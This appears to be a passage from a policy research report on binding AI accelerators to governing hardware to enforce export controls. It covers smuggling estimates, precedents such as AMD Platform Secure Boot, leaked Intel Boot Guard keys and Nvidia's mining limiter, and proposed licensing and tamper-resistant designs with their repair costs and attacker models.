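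The smuggling total is a model-based estimate. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have estimated the rest. The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if investigators have detected half of the smuggling, and ten times the known amount if they have detected a tenth.

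The estimate of 450,000 chips over two years averages about 56,000 per quarter. Rajaraman and colleagues cite $1 billion for the three months to July 2025, which would be 20,000 to 40,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 to $50,000 each. The two figures have the same order of magnitude, but this only modestly supports the estimate because they cover different periods and may share some of the same reporting.

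Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. One Shenzhen firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It was handling up to 500 of them a month and had a room of 256 servers for testing them under data-centre conditions. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per chip for work that included fixing faulty circuit boards and memory. Another firm repaired up to 200 chips a month.

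The repair volume is plausible given the smuggling estimate. If one in twenty of 450,000 chips needed a repair each year, the workshops would receive about 1,900 a month, of which these two firms could handle 700. The failure rate is a guess, and some of the A100s reached China legally before the export rules of October 2022. The workshop owners supplied their own figures to Reuters and may have wanted to look busy. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest, told Reuters that restricted chips were impractical to run without its approved support.

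Most of this work is ordinary electronics repair, and none of it shows that the workshops could defeat a cryptographic check inside a chip. But they have test servers, spare parts and technicians who are used to opening the boards. If a binding made a legitimate board swap fail, Chinese owners could not take the chip to Nvidia and would naturally turn to these firms. The firms would get requests from people with a broken controller and from people who wanted to get rid of a working one, and would have little reason to treat the two groups differently.

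Smugglers could also afford far more than car thieves. Feldgoise told Tavenner that checks on a chip's location would force smugglers to spend money getting around them, which might deter some, though he considered the amount unknowable. The smuggler in the CNAS account had 2,400 chips, so a tool at the £20,000 that police quoted for the car device would cost him about £8 a chip. A tool a hundred times as expensive would cost about £830 a chip, still only a few per cent of the chip's value.

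## Processors already tied to a board, a key or a limit

Computer makers have sold processors that start only with one company's firmware, and Nvidia has sold graphics cards that slowed down when mining cryptocurrency. These cases are few, but they involve the same sort of chips, boards and signing keys as an AI server, so they are closer precedents than car immobilizers.

### A server processor that accepts one maker's firmware

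In 2018 ServeTheHome, a website that tests servers, put a low-end AMD EPYC processor into a Dell server for a review. Afterwards the processor would not start in the site's other machines, although the staff could freely swap EPYC chips that had not been in the Dell between Supermicro and Tyan servers. ServeTheHome (2020) explained that Dell had switched on an AMD feature called Platform Secure Boot.

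The feature protects against malware that hides in a server's firmware, where it would survive reinstalling the operating system. Each EPYC chip contains a small security processor that runs separately from the main one. When the server starts, the security processor checks that the BIOS, the firmware that gets the machine running, has the server maker's digital signature. The maker signs the BIOS with a private key, and the chip needs only some record of the matching public key to check the signature.

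AMD ships its processors unlocked, so a new one works in any maker's board. The first time it starts in a board with processor locking enabled, the system sets fuses in the chip that can't be reset. After that, the processor works only in boards that use the same signing key, according to AMD's statement to ServeTheHome.

Enrolment is therefore automatic, permanent and easy for the owner to miss. The processor enforces the lock, so the lock goes wherever the processor goes. It ties the processor to the server maker's key rather than to one board, so a customer whose Dell board fails can move the processor to another Dell board. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* explains that a server motherboard may cost $600 and the two processors on it $10,000, so a lock to one board would mean throwing away the far more expensive processors whenever the board broke.

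Unlike challenge and response, a signature check doesn't prove that the other side holds a secret. Signed firmware is a file that anyone can copy. But Dell writes its firmware for its own boards, so a copy probably wouldn't run on another company's boards.

### What the lock did to used processors

Many server processors are resold. Some buyers order a server with the cheapest processor, fit a better one from another source and sell the original. Recyclers take apart old servers from large data centres, whose boards would be useless to most customers, and sell the processors and memory separately. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* warned both groups that a processor from a Dell server might now be useless to a buyer with another make of server. Nothing on the outside of the chip shows whether its fuses have been set, so the seller has to keep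 a record of where it came from.

Dell acknowledged the trade-off, telling the site that moving processors to other makes was "a rather limited use case" for customers disposing of old equipment and that it had preferred to err on the side of security. The site thought the lock would create more electronic waste, and many of its readers agreed, some angrily.

Other readers did not object, and one said their company bought millions of dollars' worth of HPE servers a year and wanted the feature. HPE had first told ServeTheHome that it used the AMD lock, then corrected itself in September 2020. It puts its root of trust in the server's management controller, which it makes itself, and burns nothing into the processor. HPE's customers could therefore get verified firmware and still sell their processors to anyone. The AMD method does more than firmware security requires, but nobody can remove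 its check by changing the board.

Lenovo went further than Dell, locking the processors in its workstations and then, by December 2021, those in some small desktops. One buyer reported that the desktop's firmware let him leave a new processor unlocked, but that the processor supplied with the machine was already locked. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Locks Threadripper 5000 Pro CPUs to P620 Workstation Systems* points out that the lock also works as an anti-theft device, since a stolen processor is worth less if it runs only in Lenovo machines.

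ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* reports that some sellers of second-hand EPYC chips had begun to say when a chip was locked. The site also proposed letting owners retire the lock at resale by blowing the chip's remaining fuses. The processor would then work in any machine with PSB off, but never again in one with it on. This would keep the protection for the first buyer and still let a recycler sell the chip. It would not work for a lock meant to restrain the owner, because the owner could retire it on the first day.

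It is hard to say how much harm the lock did, because nobody seems to have counted the locked chips or measured their resale prices. One sceptical reader searched eBay for a business version of a Ryzen desktop processor, the type Lenovo was locking, and found three sales in 90 days, against more than 100 of the ordinary version. He concluded that the outrage was out of proportion. He may be right about desktops, but these sales are weak evidence about servers, where the processors cost far more.

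The check also depends on the security of the code that performs it. AMD's security bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes a reported method of running unsigned boot code on one generation of EPYC processors with old firmware. AMD says it addressed the problem in 2021. The bulletin concerns malicious code, not whether the method could have freed a processor locked to Dell or Lenovo.

### Intel Boot Guard and the leaked keys

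Intel's Boot Guard also checks firmware against a key fixed in fuses, but the fuses are in the chipset, a separate chip that normally stays soldered to the motherboard. Owners can therefore move Intel processors from board to board, according to a reader who corrected ServeTheHome's statement that Intel had no comparable feature.

The fuses hold a hash (a short fingerprint) of the board maker's root public key, according to *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)*, by the firmware security company Binarly. The root key is used to verify a second key, which is used to verify the first block of firmware. If any check in this chain fails, the firmware doesn't run.

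In March 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and demanded $4 million. MSI didn't pay, and the group published the stolen files. According to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, Binarly found private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116.

When a website's private key is stolen, the site can get a new one and have the old one revoked. A board maker can also generate a new key, but the fuses on boards it has already sold still hold the fingerprint of the old one. Those boards would reject firmware signed under the new root key and keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen one. The MSI files contained both the root key and the second key. If only the second had leaked, MSI could have used its root key to vouch for a replacement, though it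 would also have needed a way to make the boards reject the old one. The complete remedy is to replace the hardware. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* reports that security specialists expected a long period of trouble for this reason.

The companies disagreed about how far the damage went. Binarly said that the leak affected devices from Intel, Lenovo, Supermicro and others. Supermicro told PC Gamer (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*) that its review so far had found none of its products affected. Wccftech's *MSI Breach Leaks Intel BootGuard & OEM Image Signing Keys* quotes Intel as saying that system manufacturers generate these keys and that none of them are Intel's own signing keys. This distinction matters to Intel, but it doesn't help owners of MSI boards.

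A similar leak in 2025 came from the manufacturer itself. Clevo, which builds laptops that other companies sell under their own names, had included its private Boot Guard keys in a firmware update that anyone could download. When CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a warning in October 2025, Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the files but had announced no public fix. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) found the same keys in use on laptops from other brands, including Gigabyte.

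CERT/CC notes that an attacker would need write access to the firmware chip, either by handling the machine or through a privileged update. This stops most remote criminals but not the owner, who could use the leaked key to sign any firmware. Such leaks therefore do more damage to a lock that restrains the owner than to one that protects the owner. Platform Secure Boot has the same weakness. As a ServeTheHome reader pointed out in 2020, someone with a server maker's leaked signing key could sign firmware for another company's board and use it to start a processor locked to that maker.

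### Nvidia's limit on mining

The AMD and Intel locks restrict which firmware may start a machine. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate restricted what the owner could do with it.

In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Graphics cards were good at computing the huge numbers of hashes that mining required. Nvidia designed the drivers for its new GeForce RTX 3060 to recognize Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. It offered miners a separate line of cards without display outputs. This suited gamers and let Nvidia sell to both groups.

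Critics doubted that the limit would last. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) predicted that miners would need to hack only one driver to remove the limit from every card. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman replied that the protection was "not just a driver thing" and involved a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

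Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally disabled the card's mining limit by releasing a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the code. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the handshake didn't help because the card checks for Nvidia's signature, which this driver had. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and it had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it.

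The damage was only partial because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because a check on the width of the card's connection to the computer still worked. Mining machines often connect many cards over narrow links, so this check would have caught some of them.

Nvidia then revised the limit and, from late May 2021, applied it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, whose boxes its partners labeled "Lite Hash Rate", according to Wuebbling in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards that people had already bought kept their full speed, and new buyers could see the restriction before they paid.

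NiceHash, a software company that runs a mining marketplace, announced in August 2021 that its program could reach 70 per cent of full speed on the limited cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the company's claim of 100 per cent on most of them to May 2022. Testers at a Polish hardware site confirmed the full unlock, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Two cards released in 2022 used a third version of the limit, and NiceHash soon claimed 90 per cent on those as well, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

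The revised limit held for about three months before miners recovered much of the lost speed, and for about a year before they recovered all of it. Miners worked to get around the limit because it cost them money. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day in March 2021. Halving a card's output halves its revenue but cuts its electricity bill by less than half, so the limit cost the miner at least $2.50 a day. At those prices, an operator with 1,000 such cards would have lost more than $900,000 over a year, and one program could recover the loss on every card.

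Miners also got around the limit without breaking it. Some mined Ethereum and another currency at the same time, which used the card's full capacity, and others mined currencies that the driver did not restrict. A limit on a type of use has to detect that use, and the owner can keep changing the workload to avoid detection.

Ducklin (2022), in *Ransomware with a difference*, recalls that some gamers welcomed the limit, while people who both played and mined thought it unfair, and one commenter asked whether it broke competition law. Then a criminal gang, Lapsus$, said it had stolen a terabyte of Nvidia's data and threatened to publish hardware files unless the company removed the limit from all its 30-series cards. The gang also claimed to be selling a tool to unlock the cards, which, Ducklin notes, would have lost its customers if Nvidia had agreed to the demand.

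Nvidia removed the mining limit in October 2022, in driver 522.25, without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). A month earlier, Ethereum had switched to a system that doesn't need mining. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), the new driver raised the speed of an RTX 3080 Ti mining a related currency from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second. TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, since mining was no longer profitable even at full speed.

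It isn't clear whether the limit got more cards to gamers. Card prices fell during 2022, but so did cryptocurrency prices, which would have reduced miners' demand anyway.

### A setting that hides the GPU

Nvidia's converged accelerators come closer than any other product here to a chip that works under a separate controller. Each card combines a GPU with a BlueField data-processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. Normally the server's main processor (the host) uses the GPU directly, and the DPU does its own work alongside.

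The card also has a mode called BlueField-X. According to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's manual, this mode reconfigures the switch on the card's internal data connections so that only the DPU can access the GPU directly. A query for Nvidia graphics hardware then finds nothing on the host but finds the GPU when run on the DPU. Any job for the GPU has to go through the DPU, which could in principle refuse some jobs or record them all, much as a governing controller would.

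But according to NVIDIA, an administrator turns the mode on by typing one command on the host and switching the machine off and on again. The same command with a different value turns it off. A company can use the mode to keep its own customers or staff away from the GPU, provided that it controls who has administrator rights. A regulator could not rely on it, because the rule would be meant to restrain the administrator.

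Removing the command would make the mode harder to reverse but still would not make it a binding. Judging by the documented design, the GPU would work normally on another board, because it never checks the DPU's identity and the switch does the withholding. The card supports a challenge and response, but only so that the administrator can check the card, and this has no effect on whether the GPU will run.

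### GPU chips on new boards

Rebuilding consumer graphics cards, which O'Gara and colleagues mention, can involve moving the GPU chip itself. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relays a visitor's account of a Chinese workshop in November 2023, soon after the United States tightened its export rules. The visitor described staff removing the GPU and memory chips from RTX 4090 gaming cards and fitting them to a different board with a cooler better suited to servers. One factory reportedly converted more than 4,000 cards that December. Its managers told the Financial Times that their main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*.

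By 2025 the work had moved on to the RTX 5090 and looked like ordinary manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes machines that lift the chips off, renew the solder and mount them on custom boards. Workers then test each card for 24 hours.

These reports show that even a soldered chip can be moved to another board, leaving behind any lock held on the original board. The socketed accelerators in AI servers would be easier to move. The reports concern gaming cards, however, which have no binding to defeat.

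| | AMD Platform Secure Boot | Intel Boot Guard | Nvidia Lite Hash Rate | BlueField-X mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the restriction sits | Fuses in the processor | Fuses in the chipset on the board | The driver, the card's firmware and, according to Nvidia, the GPU | A switch on the card |
| Whether it follows the chip to another board | Yes | No, if only the processor moves | Probably | No |
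| Who can lift it | Nobody, once the fuses are set | Nobody, but holders of a leaked key can sign firmware that passes | Nvidia, with a new driver; miners found workarounds | Any administrator of the host |

### How much a few cases can prove

The AMD case shows that a chipmaker can build a processor that permanently refuses other companies' firmware, leave it to server makers to turn the lock on, and sell the chip to ordinary customers. However, AMD's lock checks the firmware only when the machine starts, while a governing controller would probably have to be checked again during use.

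These processor locks have failed in more varied ways than car keys, where researchers mostly attacked weak ciphers. A thief took MSI's keys, Clevo published its own, and Nvidia signed the wrong driver, and stronger encryption would not have prevented any of these failures.

These four cases don't show how often such locks fail. Journalists write about board makers whose keys leak, but no one publishes a list of those that have kept theirs secret. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate is the only one of the four designed to stop owners from doing something profitable with their own hardware. It failed quickly, but it may have been unusually easy to study because it ran partly in a driver, on cards that miners could buy at any computer shop.

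## Engineering studies of binding accelerators to governing hardware

Dell and Lenovo have sold processors that start only with the seller's firmware, but comparable locks for AI accelerators are mostly still designs. Engineers have worked out four in some detail. Each makes the accelerator depend on something else, such as a signed file or a processor in the same case, though none is exactly a lock between an accelerator and a controller on its server board. A failed part would cause different problems in each design.

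### Licences that run out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware update that would stop an accelerator from working unless its owner had a current licence from a regulator. This idea, called offline licensing, came from earlier reports by the American research institutes CNAS and RAND.

A licence is a small file that contains an accelerator's identification number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the accelerator may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the manufacturer puts the matching public key in the firmware. When the accelerator starts, the firmware checks that the signature is valid, that the identification number matches and that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before. It then records the licence number permanently and starts a meter, which counts down as the accelerator works.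 The accelerator halts when the meter reaches zero and runs again only after the owner loads another licence. The owner can load the file by any means, including a memory stick, so the accelerator needs no internet connection.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under eight days of work at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. A smuggled accelerator would therefore stop about a week after its last licence, unless the smugglers had saved up licences beforehand. The regulator could prevent this by issuing new licences only to owners who had used their old ones.

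The permanent record must be stored where the owner can't rewrite it, most obviously in a row of fuses in the chip. Petrie guesses that an accelerator may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If it has 100 and each licence takes one, licences of the size in the example would use them up in just over two years, but an accelerator stays useful for about three. Switching off the chip also wastes the rest of the current licence, so restarts would use up the fuses faster. The regulator could issue longer licences, but smuggled chips would then run for longer too.

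Another design in the same paper needs no record. Each time the accelerator starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. A car key and immobilizer use the same kind of challenge and response, but here a distant regulator takes the place of the key. If someone put a signing key in a controller on the server board, very similar firmware could bind the accelerator to that controller. Petrie does not propose this, but it may be the smallest change to the published designs that would add the check today's boards lack.

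Under offline licensing, the accelerator disables itself when it has no valid licence, so the owner gains nothing by moving it to another board. The scheme has no controller to enrol, and a replacement accelerator needs only its own licence from the regulator. If a server board fails, a technician can move the accelerators to a good one and lose only the unused part of their licences. RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, is a little less strict, because a GPU with an expired licence would still run at 1 per cent of its performance.

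Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining because it doesn't have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing. For the same reason, miners could not have escaped it by switching currencies. But like the mining limit, it is vulnerable if the manufacturer signs a flawed release. The mining limit's worst failure was a test driver that Nvidia had signed by mistake. Owners who have a flawed release can keep using it until they install something newer, and some will choose never to update.

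### Sets of chips that accept only each other

RAND has also proposed a "fixed set", which restricts which chips an accelerator can network with. As Ansari describes it, accelerators in a pre-authorized group could exchange data at full speed, while links to any other chip would be slow. The US Commerce Department has asked for comments on a limit of less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators, carries about 900 gigabytes a second on the H100, so under this limit an outside link would be at least 900 times slower. A buyer could still use the chips to run existing models or train small ones, but would struggle to combine thousands of them for a very large training run.

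Of the four designs, this is the most like parts pairing. The accelerators correspond to the serial-numbered components, and the feature they lose is speed, because each one limits its bandwidth with accelerators outside its group. If one of eight fails, the other seven should still communicate with each other at full speed, but the replacement would be nearly useless for joint work until whoever authorized the group added it. A failed server board would matter less, because eight accelerators moved together to a new board should still recognize each other. This also means that a fixed set does not tie the accelerators to any controller on the board.

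Petrie and Aarne describe a way to enforce such a group with encryption. The operator lists the unique numbers of the accelerators that will exchange data. The guarantee processor attached to each accelerator then asks an outside authority to approve the list, or looks up the other devices' public keys in a local table. The processor creates a new key for the session, encrypts that key so that only the listed devices can read it, and uses it to encrypt everything the accelerator sends, which chips outside the group cannot then read.

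If the table already listed the spare accelerators, a technician could fit one at once, whereas an outside authority would have to approve each change. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an H100 would spend only about 3 per cent of its computing power encrypting all its own NVLink traffic.

The main objection is that developers are learning to train models with less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, including one run whose machines synchronized only every 38 minutes. These models are small compared with the largest commercial ones. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would stop a frontier training run without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

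### A guarantee processor in the same case

The sealed design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* puts the guarantee processor between the accelerator and the rest of the server. All instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through this processor, which can block them to stop work that breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. With this design, the accelerator needs few changes and its manufacturer has to reveal little about how it works.

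The guarantee processor is therefore the part that blocks use, and the accelerator would work for anyone who got it out of the case, so the case has to prevent that. Its sensors might measure the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in the walls, which changes when someone cuts or drills through. Besides wiping the keys, the response could destroy the accelerator by blowing large numbers of tiny fuses in the chip or, on chips without such fuses, by discharging capacitors into it. The sensors would run independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

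The guarantee processor would also block the accelerator if the owner did not install an update about every three months. Otherwise, an owner could avoid a new rule by ignoring the update that contained it. Petrie and Aarne suggest enforcing this requirement through licences that specify the oldest firmware version allowed. The people in charge of the rules could adjust the interval; a shorter one would put new rules into effect sooner but make more work for operators.

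The signatories could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of them had signed. If three of five governments had to sign, no single government could impose an update, and two could not block one. The designers also consider a fallback in which an accelerator with an expired licence would keep working under restrictive basic rules, such as a limit on cluster size. Owners would then have less to fear from a dispute between governments, but if the fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

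Repair is the design's weak point. If the guarantee processor breaks, a working accelerator becomes unusable, and a technician can't open the case to replace the processor. The practical answer is to replace the whole sealed unit, so enrolment would happen at a factory or an approved workshop. False alarms would also be expensive. If one case in a thousand wrongly detected tampering each year, a cluster with 100,000 accelerators in separate cases would lose 100 of them, worth $2.5 million to $5 million at an assumed $25,000 to $50,000 each.

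### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into the accelerator chip itself. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to an authority. The authority signs it and returns the result as a licence. After verifying the signature, the block increases its allowance of operations, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's results become useless.

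A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million transistors, which would add about 0.5 per cent to the H100's 80 billion.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few for a block protected against attackers who measure its power use or deliberately disturb it. Smartcards and payment terminals need much extra circuitry for this protection. But blocks four times as large would take up only 2 per cent of the chip, so the objection applies more to the design work than to the cost of the silicon.

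The number of licences is more of a problem. If each block needed a new licence twice a day, an accelerator with 10,000 blocks would use 20,000 licences a day, and a million such accelerators would need about 230,000 signatures a second. A data centre that lost contact with the authority would also soon stop, so the paper suggests licences that last for days.

The blocks in the main design contain only public keys, which are no use to a thief. But anyone who stole the authority's private key could license every chip that relies on it. Petrie would require several parties to sign each licence and would use different keys for different batches of chips, so that each key covers fewer chips. If the authority lost its keys, every chip that relied on them would stop, so it would need several well-guarded backups.

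If a server board fails, its accelerators can move to another board and get new licences. A failed block on a chip could be more serious. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a way that stopped its work, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one. Manufacturers already sell chips with a few faulty sections switched off and could probably treat some of these failures the same way.

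| | Firmware licence | Fixed set | Sealed guarantee processor | Embedded security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the accelerator depends on | A regulator's signature | The other chips in its group | The processor in its case | Signatures for thousands of blocks |
| Which side refuses | The accelerator | Each accelerator, towards outsiders | The guarantee processor, backed by the case | The accelerator, block by block |
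| Who enrols a replacement accelerator | The regulator, with a new licence | Whoever authorized the group | A factory or approved workshop | The authority, with new licences |
| What a failed board or controller does to a working accelerator | Little, since it can move to another board | Little, if the group stays together | A failed guarantee processor makes it unusable | Little, since it can move to another board |
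| Whether chips already sold could have it | Yes, if their security features suffice | Perhaps, through added network hardware | Perhaps, in a retrofitted case | No |

### What firmware can add to chips already sold

Of the four designs, only offline licensing could be added to deployed accelerators without new hardware. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six months, and that owners could have the update within a year. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 suggested that the chip already had the main features it needed, because it accepts only firmware with the right signature and can refuse older versions.

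The estimate assumed that the manufacturer would cooperate, but owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. This would probably work on large cloud companies, but not on smugglers, who have no warranty and buy through shell companies. An update would therefore do little about chips that have already been smuggled, though loading it at the factory could stop chips smuggled later.

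In device attestation, a chip signs a report on its own firmware. This would let a regulator confirm that an owner had installed a firmware update, but it cannot stop the chip from computing.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising way to add a guarantee processor to existing machines is to replace the network card and put the hardware in a tamper-evident case. They estimate that developing a suitable case would take one to three years and that the whole programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Deployment could follow in two to four years if the new parts fitted existing machines easily. But the network card handles only traffic between servers, so this version of the interlock would miss the data that accelerators in the same server exchange over NVLink.

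Security blocks and the fuses that would let a sealed case disable the chip from within both need new silicon. Ansari's April 2026 ratings reflect the early stage of the work. Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing, the sealed guarantee processor and the embedded off-switches as "requires R&D". Speed limits built into a chip's own links are "speculative", a lower rating for ideas without a clear way to build them, although limits on the network outside the chip are "near-term". Ansari rates remote disablement as a research problem technically and as speculative politically.

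### The repair burden

How much a binding would add to ordinary repairs depends on how often parts fail. Petrie and Aarne cite figures from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults.

If all 466 interruptions were unexpected, hardware caused 363 of them. Sixteen thousand accelerators ran for 54 days, or 864,000 accelerator-days, so hardware caused about 0.15 interruptions per accelerator per year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 42 hardware interruptions a day.

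These are interruptions, not replacements. A restart probably cleared many of the faults, and others may have needed only a new cable. The table therefore shows results if 10, 30 or 100 per cent of the faults required a part that someone had to enrol. It assumes that each server has eight accelerators, all idle until enrolment is complete, so the number idle is eight times the enrolments per day times the wait in days.

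| Share of hardware faults that need an enrolment | Enrolments a day | Accelerators idle with a three-day wait | Accelerators idle with a two-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 100 (0.1%) | 470 (0.5%) |
| 30% | 13 | 300 (0.3%) | 1,400 (1.4%) |
| 100% | 42 | 1,000 (1.0%) | 4,700 (4.7%) |

The waiting time matters as much as the failure rate. If enrolment took an hour, the middle row would have only about four idle accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a total cost of 1 to 2 per cent for governing hardware. A two-week wait already causes a loss of 1.4 per cent, not counting the price of the hardware.

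Operators could shorten the wait by keeping spares, but a spare controller that any accelerator would accept would also be useful to smugglers. A compromise would be to enrol spares in advance for one data centre, so that a stolen spare would work only with accelerators from that site. AMD's processor lock does roughly the same for a whole brand.

Faults would be a bigger problem for sealed units. In the table's middle case, each accelerator has a 4.6 per cent chance a year of a fault that needs a new part. A case of eight would then have about a two in three chance of at least one such fault within three years. A case around a full rack of 72 accelerators, the size of Nvidia's larger systems, would have about ten on average over the same period. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators so that the rest can keep running. This would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where all the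 accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

Each of these figures could be several times too high or too low. Hardware often fails more in its first months, and Meta counted only faults that interrupted the job. Petrie and Aarne recommend investigating how often accelerators need maintenance before committing to a sealed design.

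### Minutes for the thief, years for the owner

An immobilizer must resist a thief who has a few minutes and no key, whereas a design that binds an accelerator to governing hardware must resist the chip's owner, who can spend years on the problem in a private building and may have valid licences to study.

The owner could be anyone from a cautious company to a hostile government, and Ansari divides possible attackers into three tiers. Companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence checks and avoid breaking into hardware. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack some chips. States have specialized laboratories and might also tamper with a chip's design or manufacture before it goes on sale.

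| | Car thief | Company under regulation | Well-funded smuggler | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the device | Minutes | Years | Years | Years |
| Authorization | None | Valid licences | None after diversion | Perhaps a role in issuing it |
| Resources | A tool someone else designed | Its own engineers, but few it can trust with the secret | Up to about $1 billion in Petrie's 2025 scenario | Specialized laboratories and hundreds or thousands of staff |
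| Number of devices | One at a time | A few, or a data centre | 10,000 or more | Whole clusters |
| Main deterrent | Being caught | Inspection, informers and the loss of future supplies | Cost per chip | Discovery by other governments |

A large number of chips helps the defender if each one needs separate physical work. The attacker's cost per chip is the cost of research divided by the number of chips, plus the cost of the work on each one. If research costs $20 million and a smuggler has 20,000 chips, research adds only $1,000 per chip, so a flaw that software can exploit would make the whole attack cheap.

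If an attacker had to alter each chip in a laboratory, that work would account for most of the cost. The embedded blocks are meant to raise this cost, since the attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Assuming each alteration takes an hour, 5,000 alterations would occupy one machine for about seven months per chip. Petrie's $1 billion project would have $100,000 to spend on each of 10,000 chips, so it would have to make the alterations much faster or find a flaw that let it skip most of them.

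Carmakers were also in a worse position in some respects, because they sold to millions of drivers and could not ask to see the cars again. According to Petrie, large companies own most AI chips, so a regulator would have far fewer owners to deal with. Only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make the most advanced processors. A cloud company that tampers with its accelerators may lose access to the next generation, whereas a car thief doesn't depend on Volkswagen for future cars.

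Accelerators also depend on the manufacturer's software more than cars did in the 1990s. Nvidia's proprietary drivers translate programs into instructions for its chips, and an owner who stops updating them to avoid a lock gives up later improvements and support for new kinds of models. It is unclear how much this matters, since cryptocurrency miners kept using an old driver when it suited them and Chinese workshops already repair Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help.

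Inspectors can visit a data centre to look for tampering, whereas nobody checks whether drivers have removed their immobilizers. If an operator had tampered with 1 per cent of its accelerators, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. Inspectors would need a complete list of the chips and would have to be able to recognize tampering. An operator might also report the altered chips as lost to keep them out of the sample.

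All three advantages apply mostly to owners the regulator knows. Smugglers buy through intermediaries and do not let inspectors in, so the lock has to work on its own once the chips have disappeared. This is the best argument for licences that expire. A car accepts an enrolled key for life, while a diverted accelerator that needs a fresh signature would stop working after a week or a few months even if nobody found it. But legitimate owners would also depend on the authority that issues the signatures for as long as they used the chips.

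### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

Ansari argues that governing hardware does not have to be unbreakable. To deter companies and smugglers, breaking the lock only has to cost more than obeying the rules. A state could probably break some chips whatever the designers did, so the hardware should ensure that a state's tampering leaves traces. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use seals and cameras to check that governments have not diverted nuclear material. A government could break a seal and reach the material, but other governments would find out.

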